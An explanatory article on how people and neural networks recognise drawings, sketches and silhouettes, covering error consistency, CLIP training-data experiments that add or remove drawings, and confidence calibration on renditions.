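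People did better on edge drawings than on silhouettes, presumably because the lines inside a drawn cat show its face and legs, while the networks did better on silhouettes. Thin lines seem to cause the networks more errors than missing detail does, which fits with AlexNet and GoogLeNet giving high scores to the labels "safety pin" and "hook" for TU-Berlin sketches.

In the 2021 study, people also did better than the models on real sketches, but the best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. Those 12 include rotated pictures, pictures in false colours and photographs repainted in the style of paintings, most of which people rarely see. This roughly matches the contrast that Kubilius and colleagues found, but there are exceptions. For example, people did better on cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, although they have little practice at recognising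 them. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have scored higher with more time.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make their errors on different pictures. *Error consistency* measures how far their errors coincide beyond what chance would produce. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two accuracies, and let *c*_obs be the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their errors were unrelated, this share would be

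$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, though not necessarily with the same wrong answers. In this invented example, a person and a network classify 100 sketches of animals.

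| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 26 |
| Person wrong | 6 | 14 |

The person's accuracy is 80% and the network's is 60%. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the sketches. They agree on 54 + 14 = 68%, so κ is 0.12/0.44, or 0.27. Even if the network had failed on every sketch that the person got wrong, κ would have been only 0.55, because the network makes more errors than the person and they would still have disagreed on 20% of the sketches.

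That limit matters for the edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that κ between people and networks was close to zero on these drawings, and concluded that the two very probably use different strategies. But if one observer gets 87% right and another gets 23%, they must disagree on at least 64% of the pictures, which limits κ to about 0.08. A value near zero was therefore almost unavoidable and adds little to what the accuracies already show. On silhouettes, the average accuracies would allow a κ of about 0.42, so the measure is more informative there.

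Comparisons between networks don't have this problem, because the networks' accuracies are closer together. The 2021 study gives these values of κ for an ordinary ResNet-50 and three other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

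On sketches and edge drawings, changing the training images altered ResNet-50's errors more than changing the architecture did. Two photo-trained networks with different architectures tend to fail on the same sketches, so using one to check the other provides a less independent check than one might expect.

Some models trained on far larger collections made more human-like errors on the sketches, including CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and a network trained on 940 million pictures. Geirhos and colleagues report that the more accurate a model was on sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes, the more its errors resembled people's. This may be partly arithmetic, because the highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level.

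It is harder to say why these models did better. Collections of that size probably include many drawings, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear which pictures count as unfamiliar to such a model. They did rule out cleaner labels as the source of CLIP's advantage. When they relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, it was hardly more robust than an ordinary one. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did fairly poorly on nearly all the sets, which suggests that a huge collection of web pictures is not enough by itself.

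### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words. According to *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), they perform better, relative to people, at recognising outlines and silhouettes than at judging simple properties such as line length or circle size.

By 2026, many models were more accurate than people on silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on half of the 160 silhouettes from 2018 and compared them with the same ten people. The people averaged 72% on this half, and 34 of the models scored higher. Only four of those 34 had errors as consistent with people's as people's errors are with each other's. Claude Opus 4.6 came first.

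Agreement between two people's errors averaged κ = 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across pairs, so people have no single pattern of errors for a model to match. SigLIP, an image network trained with captions, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and shared nearly as many errors with them as they did with one another.

These results are not evidence about training on photographs alone. Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to fit a simple classifier to the features of each of the 15 image networks. With this classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave people's most common answer for 71% of the test silhouettes. Without it, ResNet-50 had classified 54% of the full set correctly. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they again suggest that the features contain more information than the original last layer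 uses. The commercial models answered without an added classifier, but they were almost certainly trained on drawings from the web, and perhaps on these silhouettes, which have been public for years.

### Recognising drawings without practice

Kubilius and colleagues write that people can switch from photographs to line drawings even without prior experience. They cite *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (1962), in which Hochberg and Brooks studied one boy to test whether a child has to be taught what pictures mean. The boy learned his words from toys and other solid objects. His parents kept pictures away from him where they could, and never named one in front of him.

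The boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study still saw some pictures before he was tested. There was a Japanese print on a wall at home, there were billboards along the roads, and his high chair had a picture of babies on it. He also came across a picture book or the label on a jar of baby food six times. By 19 months he was actively looking for pictures. He shouted "dog" when he saw a horse on the television in the next room, and he pointed at the babies on his chair and said "baby". The testing began then because his parents could no longer ignore this.

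They handed the boy 21 pictures one at a time, of objects such as a car, a shoe, a doll and keys. With one exception, he saw the line drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't carry the name over from the photograph to the drawing. Two judges who had not been in the room listened to the recordings and tried to work out what each picture showed. They knew how the boy pronounced his words and had a list of eight possible names. Both judges identified far more of the line drawings than chance would explain (*p* well under 0.01).

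One child and a few drawings of familiar things are weak evidence for a claim about people in general. Hochberg and Brooks accept that a child who had never seen any picture might have failed, though they think it unlikely. They conclude only that at least some of the ability is unlearned. In their account, the boy responded to lines on paper as he had learned to respond to the edges of real surfaces.

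According to the summary of *Pictorial Perception and Culture* (1972), Deregowski's article on experiments in Africa, perceiving pictures "calls for some form of learning". This conflicts with the 1962 result only if both concern the same skill. The one earlier study of African viewers that Hochberg and Brooks mention tested where people placed the depicted objects in space, not whether they recognised them. A viewer might recognise a drawn antelope at once and still have to learn the conventions that make it look far away.

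In *Pictures for the Blind*, Heller describes experiments in which participants had to find by touch which of three pictures showed, for example, a table. They were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Heller attributes part of the difficulty people sometimes have with tactile pictures to unfamiliarity. People also did much better when they didn't have to come up with a name, so scores from tests with a few options, like the one Kubilius and colleagues used, are not comparable with scores from free naming.

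Other evidence shows that people recognise drawings early in life or quickly, but not that they can do so without practice. Children recognise a face drawn as a circle with two dots from a very early age, according to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, but many young children have already seen picture books. Singer and colleagues (2023) found that information about an object's category emerges in the brain about as fast for drawings as for colour photographs, but a lifetime of looking at drawings could also produce that result.

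Even the boy is a poor match for a classifier trained only on photographs. He had seen a few unlabelled pictures from the target domain, so his case is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. His source domain was also different. He had handled solid toys and seen them from many sides as he moved around, which teaches more about where an object's surface ends than still photographs do.

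Human performance therefore can't show that training on photographs alone should be enough for a classifier. It does show that most of these drawings contain the information a classifier needs, and the boy's results suggest that a learner can use some of that information without any labelled drawings. Researchers don't know how much of people's advantage comes from their experience of drawings, because they can't raise a group of children without drawings, though they can remove drawings from a network's training data.

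## Changing how many drawings are in the training data

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network that did far better on renditions than ordinary ImageNet networks. Its 400 million captioned training pictures came from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), so they almost certainly include drawings. CLIP might do better because it generalises better from photographs, or because it learned from drawings. To find out which, researchers have trained copies of CLIP on data with more or fewer drawings.

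### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, *u*, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, *v*. CLIP scales both lists to length 1, so that their product *u*·*v* (the cosine similarity) is at most 1 and is higher when the lists are more alike. In training, CLIP takes a large batch of *N* pictures with their captions and learns to match each picture to its own caption by minimising

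$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}$$

where *s* is a scale that training also adjusts. This is the usual softmax loss, with the captions in the batch taking the place of classes. A second term matches each caption to its picture in the same way, and researchers call the sum a *contrastive loss*.

To classify animals with CLIP, someone writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase most similar to the picture. Suppose a cartoon has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog phrase, 0.25 to the horse phrase and 0.20 to the elephant phrase, and *s* is 100. The logits are then 28, 25 and 20, and the probability of dog is 0.95.

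Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the test classes. The term can be misleading, since CLIP may already have trained on thousands of pictures with captions like "cartoon dog".

One of the models OpenAI released, ViT-B/32, is a transformer that divides each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report that it is 63.4% accurate on ImageNet photographs, 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ResNet-50 does better on the photographs, at about 76%, but gets only 36.1% on ImageNet-R and about 22% on ImageNet-Sketch.

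### Effective robustness

Among networks trained on ImageNet, those that are more accurate on photographs are usually more accurate on sketches too. Effective robustness measures how far a network departs from that trend. If β(*a*) is the accuracy on sketches that the trend predicts for a network with accuracy *a* on photographs, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on sketches} - \beta(\text{accuracy on photographs})$$

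Suppose ImageNet networks that classify 60%, 70% and 80% of photographs correctly get 12%, 18% and 24% of sketches right. The trend predicts that a network that gets 65% of photographs right will get 15% of sketches right. If it actually gets 40% of sketches right, its effective robustness is 25 percentage points. Real trends are less straight, so researchers usually replace each accuracy *a* with ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) before fitting a line.

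High effective robustness doesn't show that a network has generalised. A network trained only on sketches would classify sketches well and photographs poorly, so its effective robustness on sketches would be very high even though sketches would not be a new domain for it.

### Pictures, captions or training method

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet network in several ways at once. The slides *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (Fang, Wortsman and colleagues) list four: the contrastive loss, the use of language in training, the number of examples and the collection they came from. The full study, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

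Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions for nearly 450,000 ImageNet photographs to separate the effect of captions from that of the pictures. They trained CLIP on the photographs with their captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their class labels. They used CLIP's version of ResNet-50 for both and repeated the training on subsets of different sizes. If language made CLIP robust, the network trained on captions should have risen above the trend for ImageNet networks.

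Networks trained on the same pictures had similar effective robustness, whether they learned from captions, from labels, or first by matching altered copies of the same picture. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the range of pictures in its training data, and that language, the loss function and the number of examples contribute little.

They did not identify which pictures were responsible. *Quality Not Quantity* compares six sources of captioned web pictures, including LAION and Shutterstock, and finds that none is best on every kind of shift. A network trained on two sources combined is more robust than one trained on the worse source alone, but less robust than one trained on the better source alone. Differences in the number of drawings in each source could produce that pattern, but so could many other differences.

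Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, dispute the claim that the training method hardly matters. They trained ordinary classifiers on web pictures, which they labeled by searching each caption for class names. One caption mentions an elephant and a zoo, both of which are on their list of terms. They discard a picture like this under their strictest rule, because its caption matches two classes, but label it "elephant" under a looser one.

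These classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP when both were trained on pictures from LAION, but always less robust when both were trained on pictures from YFCC, a Flickr collection. This suggests that the pictures alone don't determine robustness.

Selecting pictures by their captions also raised accuracy. CLIP trained on two million random YFCC pictures averaged 5.4% accuracy across four shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP trained on a similar number of pictures whose captions matched a class averaged 10.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs also rose, from 11.9% to 16.7%, so some of the gain was general improvement. All these accuracies are very low, and Feuer and colleagues caution against extending trends from weak networks to strong ones.

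### Removing the pictures most like the test drawings

OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so outside researchers can't count the drawings in it. Many use LAION-400M instead, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

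They also measured how closely each test picture resembled its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that another CLIP model produced for them. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. This alone doesn't show that the copies raised accuracy, because a sketch that many websites have copied may also be unusually clear.

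Removing pictures and retraining gives stronger evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed pictures that closely resembled others in LAION, which halved the collection and hardly affected accuracy. They next removed large numbers of the pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy on it fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the least similar pictures reduced accuracy only a little, even when they removed half the remaining collection.

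Their main experiment removed far fewer pictures. The aim was to make LAION no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. For a test picture *t*, they deleted every LAION picture *x* for which

$$u_t \cdot u_x > \max_{y \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} u_t \cdot u_y$$

Suppose a test picture is a sketch of a dog, and the most similar ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule deletes any LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, which would include copies of the sketch and very similar drawings of dogs. A sketch of a cat with a similarity of 0.5 stays, unless it is too similar to some other test picture.

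Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added ImageNet's training photographs to the halved LAION collection, then trained ViT-B/32 from scratch on the full and pruned versions.

| Training data for CLIP ViT-B/32 | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 63.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 73.5% | 49.4% |
| Halved LAION with ImageNet | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
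| The same, pruned for ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| The same, pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, pruned for six test sets | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million training pictures that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch, about 4% of the data, and accuracy on the sketches fell by 5.4 points. The pruned network still had an effective robustness of about 30 points, meaning that it scored that far above the roughly 14% expected on sketches from an ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs (68.3%). They concluded that close resemblance to the test pictures explains only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on them.

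That conclusion holds for near-duplicates and close matches, but the pruned data still contained many drawings. The researchers acknowledged that CLIP might combine what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. They did not try to remove every drawing, because that would require a nearly perfect program for recognising drawings and a clear definition of a drawing. They weren't sure, for example, whether to count tattoos or a small sketch printed on an object in a photograph.

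### Separating photographs from drawings

Some of the same researchers took on that task a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They first labelled 19,000 random pictures from the halved LAION collection as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. They called a picture natural if it kept fine surface detail, even if it was a high-quality computer image, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand was ambiguous, as was a sculpture with real objects around it.

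One annotator labelled the pictures, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, and then went over the labels. To check them, two other annotators relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of these.

The researchers used these labels to train programs that could sort the whole collection. To find natural pictures, they trained a CLIP image network further to tell the three kinds apart. To find renditions, they used a method that estimates how much more likely a picture is to come from one group than from another. They set each program's threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a validation set were of the right kind. At those thresholds, the programs found only 41% of the natural pictures and 35% of the renditions.

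This strict sorting produced two training sets from about 200 million pictures: LAION-Natural, with 57 million, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The researchers left out the rest, nearly two thirds of the collection.

LAION-Natural probably still contains some drawings. In a separate test, 95% of the pictures that the program accepted as natural really were natural. The share may be higher in LAION itself, where natural pictures are more common than in the test, but even a 1% error would leave more than half a million ambiguous pictures or renditions among LAION-Natural's 57 million pictures. Any remaining drawings would probably help a network trained on LAION-Natural to classify renditions, so removing all drawings may have a larger effect than the researchers measured.

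The researchers also applied the programs to ImageNet. At the strict setting, they found that at least 0.4% of its training pictures, about 5,000, were renditions. To see whether these mattered, they trained one ResNet-50 on about a million ImageNet pictures that the natural-picture program had accepted at a looser setting, and another on a similar number of unsorted ImageNet pictures. They found no significant difference between the two on any test set. This makes it reasonable to treat ordinary ImageNet networks as trained on photographs alone.

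### Photographs among the test drawings

The test sets also contain pictures from the wrong domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the programs at their ordinary settings and report that at least 5% of the pictures are misplaced in ImageNet-R and in the real, clipart, painting and infograph domains of DomainNet. They also labelled 1,000 pictures from each test set by hand and ran the programs at the strict setting, which picks out only the clearest cases. The table gives the percentage of natural pictures in each rendition set, and of renditions in DomainNet real.

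| Test set | Labelled by hand | Ordinary setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| DomainNet clipart | 4.8% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| DomainNet painting | 10.1% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| DomainNet infograph | 13.4% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| DomainNet real | 11.1% | 7.6% | 4.0% |

The hand labels support the 5% figure for painting, infograph and real, and nearly support it for clipart. They give only 2.2% for ImageNet-R. The programs may misclassify ImageNet-R's photographs of sculptures and toys as natural pictures.

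If the photographs in ImageNet-R are as easy as ImageNet's own, ResNet-50 would get about 92% of them right. Its 36.1% accuracy on the whole set would then mean about 35% on the actual renditions if 2.2% of the pictures are photographs, and about 30% if 9.8% are. Judging by this alone, the 56-point drop that Hendrycks and colleagues measured is more likely to be too small than too large.

To avoid the problem, Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets by keeping only pictures that the strict programs accepted as the right kind. This cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. Most of the dropped pictures were unclear cases rather than photographs, so the cleaned sets contain the most obvious renditions, which may not be typical of drawings.

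### Training with and without drawings

The researchers then trained several CLIP ViT-B/32 networks from scratch, each on 57 million pictures. They trained one on LAION-Natural alone. For others, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural pictures with renditions. They also trained one on a random sample of the halved LAION collection. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of natural pictures and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet domains.

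| 57 million training pictures | Natural, original sets | Renditions, original sets | Natural, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On the cleaned sets, replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on natural pictures barely changed. Because the networks had the same design and were trained on the same number of pictures, this is the clearest evidence so far that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on drawings in its training data.

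The replacement may have changed the mix of objects as well as the style, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in the two collections. If animals are more common in web drawings than in web photographs, for example, the network also saw more animals, and part of the gain would come from that. But a network with better training on the test classes should also have improved on natural pictures, and this one didn't.

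Cleaning the test sets lowered accuracy on renditions by four points for the natural-only network but slightly raised accuracy for the networks trained with 13 or 16 million renditions. One would expect this if photographs among the test drawings had been helping the natural-only network.

An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above the less than 1% expected from guessing, so the network evidently learned something about drawings from natural pictures. But tens of millions of extra photographs from the web did little to close the gap between photographs and drawings. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the natural-only network's effective robustness was much closer to that of an ordinary ImageNet network than to that of a network trained on LAION-Rendition.

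When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their programs on the 2023 data pruned for similarity, they found that 11 to 13 million of about 16 million clear renditions remained. The pruning had removed the drawings most like the test pictures and left most of the others. The 2023 result therefore shows that CLIP can do well on a sketch without having seen a close match, as long as it has trained on many other drawings.

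### How many drawings to add

The best proportion of drawings is unclear because the 2024 paper contradicts itself. In the text, overall performance is best with one to three natural pictures per rendition, but in a figure caption it is best with one to three renditions per natural picture.

The published accuracies don't show which range is right. Increasing the renditions from 13 to 16 million out of 57 million images, or from about 1:3.4 to 1:2.6 relative to natural pictures, raised accuracy on the cleaned renditions by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by 0.4. This suggests that more drawings were still worth adding at that point, which is consistent with either range. Only equal numbers of drawings and natural pictures would fall within both.

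"Best" here also means giving equal weight to average accuracy on renditions and on natural pictures. The more often someone classifies cartoons rather than natural pictures, the more drawings they would want in the training data.

A fairly small share of drawings in the training data gives most of the benefit. An estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample of LAION is renditions, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million pictures. The network trained on this sample reached 39.6% accuracy on cleaned renditions, about one percentage point less than with 13 million renditions. The comparison is not exact, because the random sample also includes many ambiguous pictures, some of which are partly drawn.

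In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the number of natural pictures fixed and added renditions. When that number was larger, the networks needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures. Someone with plenty of animal photographs who wants to classify animal cartoons should gain more from collecting some cartoons than from collecting more photographs.

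### Larger networks and newer models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger collections. They compared natural-only networks with networks trained on random samples of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million pictures. On most rendition sets, the natural-only network was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other, and this ratio stayed much the same as the collections grew. For other architectures and training methods, they rely on Fang and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the same data have similar effective robustness.

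Their argument is reasonable, but they tested it over a limited range. Fifty-seven million pictures is about a seventh of what OpenAI used for CLIP, and every CLIP network in the experiments was a ViT-B/32. Feuer and colleagues also found that the loss and the choice of labels can change robustness when the pictures come from the same source.

The ratio of 0.4 can't stay constant indefinitely either, because accuracy on renditions can't exceed 100%. Once a network trained with drawings gets close to that limit, any further improvement in the natural-only network will raise the ratio. Larger networks will probably also depend on drawings in their training data, but how much is uncertain.

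The CLIP accuracies from 2021 to 2024 don't show how well the best models classify drawings in 2026. ViT-B/32 is a small network by current standards, and most of the models in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test did better than people. Like CLIP, most general-purpose models today learn from web pictures, which include drawings.

Whether a model learned from photographs or from other cartoons makes no difference to someone who wants to classify ordinary cartoon animals. It matters more for a style that is rare on the web, such as one artist's unusual way of drawing horses. A model's high score on common styles may not predict its accuracy on a rare style, which could be closer to that of a network trained without drawings.

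## Measured confidence on cartoons, sketches and other renditions

Errors on cartoons do less harm when confidence falls with accuracy, because users can see that the answers are less reliable. Confidence that is too high overall can still be useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a network is 0.95 confident about each of the 50 cartoons it gets right and 0.85 confident about each of the 50 it gets wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 50%, but rejecting answers below 0.90 removes every error.

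### How far mean confidence falls on sketches

Calibration studies usually publish ECE rather than mean confidence. But ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy:

$$\bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

A network's accuracy and ECE therefore set limits on its mean confidence. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of several pretrained ImageNet networks from the PyTorch library. ResNet-50 had an ECE of 3.65% on photographs and 22.32% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy on photographs is 76.1%, so its mean confidence there was between about 72% and 80%. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets roughly 22% to 25% of the sketches right, so its mean confidence on them was at most about 47%, at least 25 points lower than on photographs.

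ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 51 to 54 points on sketches. If the network was overconfident there at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was about 45% to 47%. That is a fall of 25 to 35 points, about half to two thirds of the fall in accuracy. Underconfidence is hard to believe, since a network that was underconfident by 22 points would have had a mean confidence close to zero on the sketches.

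The table gives the ECE of five networks. The corrupted photographs have noise, blur and similar damage at the strongest of five levels.

| Network | Photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches | Sketches, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.65% | 13.82% | 22.32% | 2.06% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.53% | 12.57% | 20.13% | 1.67% |
| Swin-B | 5.05% | 12.03% | 24.61% | 6.50% |
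| ViT-B/16 | 5.62% | 8.28% | 16.57% | 5.75% |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.39% | 7.69% | 14.22% | 4.99% |

All five networks were worse calibrated on sketches than on heavily damaged photographs. Three of the five are transformers, including both the best and the worst calibrated on sketches.

### Which pictures set the temperature

Temperature scaling seems to correct most of the miscalibration, cutting ResNet-50's ECE on sketches from 22.32% to 2.06%. How useful this is depends on which pictures the researchers used to choose the temperature. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe them only as "a validation set", but judging by the numbers, they were probably labelled sketches.

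On photographs, ResNet-50's mean confidence was within four points of its accuracy, so the best temperature for photographs must be fairly close to 1. Reaching an ECE of 2% on sketches required a temperature that lowered mean confidence by about 20 points. That temperature would make the network badly underconfident on photographs, yet ECE on photographs after scaling was only 2.17%. The researchers therefore almost certainly fitted a separate temperature for sketches using their labels, which isn't possible for someone with no labelled sketches.

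Dong and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the temperature comes from the source domain. They also included an "oracle" correction that uses labels from the target domain. For PACS, they followed the usual practice of training on all styles but one and testing on the one left out, so no network trained on photographs alone. For ImageNet-Sketch, they trained only on ImageNet.

| Test pictures | Network | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from source | Correction with target labels |
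|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS cartoons | ResNet-50 | 25.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| PACS cartoons | DenseNet-121 | 18.4% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| PACS cartoons | Wide ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 2.7% |
| PACS sketches | ResNet-50 | 23.1% | 23.4% | 1.5% |
| PACS sketches | DenseNet-121 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 2.7% |
| PACS sketches | Wide ResNet-50 | 19.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-152 | 64.3% | 62.8% | 1.5% |
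| ImageNet-Sketch | DenseNet-161 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-L | 55.8% | 53.7% | 1.5% |

A temperature from the source domain barely changed ECE on drawings, and once made it slightly worse. Labels from the target domain removed most of the error in every case. This supports the inference about ResNet-50's 2.06%, and also suggests that labelling some cartoons is a very effective way to correct confidence on cartoons. (Methods that use only unlabelled drawings fall between these two extremes.)

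In PACS, the networks were worse calibrated on paintings than on cartoons, with an ECE on paintings of 33.1% for ResNet-50, 23.2% for DenseNet-121 and 29.9% for Wide ResNet-50. But the order depends partly on the measure. Dong and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which checks the probabilities given to every class and not just the predicted class. By that measure, DenseNet-121 did worse on cartoons (17.1%) than on paintings (14.4%), and worst on sketches (20.3%).

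### Why the published figures differ so much

ViT-L's ECE on ImageNet-Sketch is 55.8%, more than three times the 16.57% that Guo, Tao and colleagues report for ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer of the same kind. DenseNet-161's ECE is 69.1%, compared with 20.13% for DenseNet-121. The test pictures are the same, and differences in how researchers calculate ECE are far too small to explain gaps this large.

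The networks must have differed greatly in confidence. The gap between DenseNet-161's confidence and its accuracy on sketches was 69 percentage points, so if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was at least 69%. ResNet-50's mean confidence on sketches was at most about 47%.

Differences in training probably explain most of this. Dong and colleagues trained their own networks for 100 passes through the training pictures, whereas the PyTorch networks were already trained. That much training may have kept raising the confidence of Dong and colleagues' networks.

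The PACS results suggest that the networks were also unusually inaccurate. ResNet-50 had an ECE of 22.3% when photographs were the style left out. An overconfident network's accuracy and ECE can't add up to more than 100%, so its accuracy on photographs was at most about 78%. In the same test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 97.8% accuracy from a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. Dong and colleagues may not have started from such weights, or their training may have overwritten much of what the weights contained. Either way, ECE values above 50% probably overstate how badly a well-trained ImageNet network is calibrated on sketches.

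Dong and colleagues also contrast ViT-L's 55.8% on sketches with an ECE of 1.47% on ImageNet photographs. But they report the same 1.47%, with the same spread over ten runs, for ViT-L on sketches after the correction with sketch labels. The two sets of figures also match in the rows for PACS and handwritten digits. One set was probably copied from the other, so 1.47% may not have been measured on photographs. The contrast itself is not in doubt, since all five PyTorch networks had an ECE below 7% on photographs and above 14% on sketches.

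### When one temperature is not enough

The three transformers still had an ECE of 5% to 6.5% even with a temperature apparently fitted on sketches. A single temperature can fix confidence that is too high by a similar amount on every picture, but it works less well when the error varies from picture to picture.

Guo, Tao and colleagues trace part of this variation to the *margin*, the difference between the two highest logits. Suppose a network gives one drawing of a dog a probability of 0.58 for husky and 0.42 for malamute, and gives another drawing 0.60 for husky and 0.01 for each of 40 other classes. The confidences are nearly equal, but the margin is 0.3 for the first drawing and 4.1 for the second. A temperature of 2 lowers confidence to 0.54 for the first drawing and 0.16 for the second, so the first drawing now has the higher confidence.

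Their method, SMART, uses a tiny network with 49 adjustable numbers to choose a temperature for each picture from its margin. The network learns from labelled pictures by minimising a smoothed version of ECE rather than the negative log-likelihood, because the researchers found that one can rise while the other falls. When they trained SMART on photographs with the negative log-likelihood, that loss kept falling for 80 passes, but ECE began to rise after 30. With the smoothed ECE, SMART reduced all five networks' ECE on ImageNet-Sketch to between 0.6% and 1.3%. These results, like the 2.06% for ordinary temperature scaling, probably depend on labelled sketches.

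### Accuracy, size and architecture on ImageNet-R

Minderer and colleagues made the broadest comparison on renditions. They published measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each a set of networks with the same basic design but different sizes or training. Their main analysis covers seven families, including ViT, CLIP, AlexNet, BiT (a group of large ResNets) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. For ImageNet-R, they calculated confidence from only the logits of its 200 classes, so these results aren't comparable with those for ImageNet-Sketch. They plot the ImageNet-R values but don't list them.

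The plots show each model's ECE before and after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues fitted the temperature on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and kept it for the renditions, as someone without labelled renditions would have to do. This removes general overconfidence or underconfidence on photographs, so the ECE that remains on ImageNet-R is closer to the effect of the shift.

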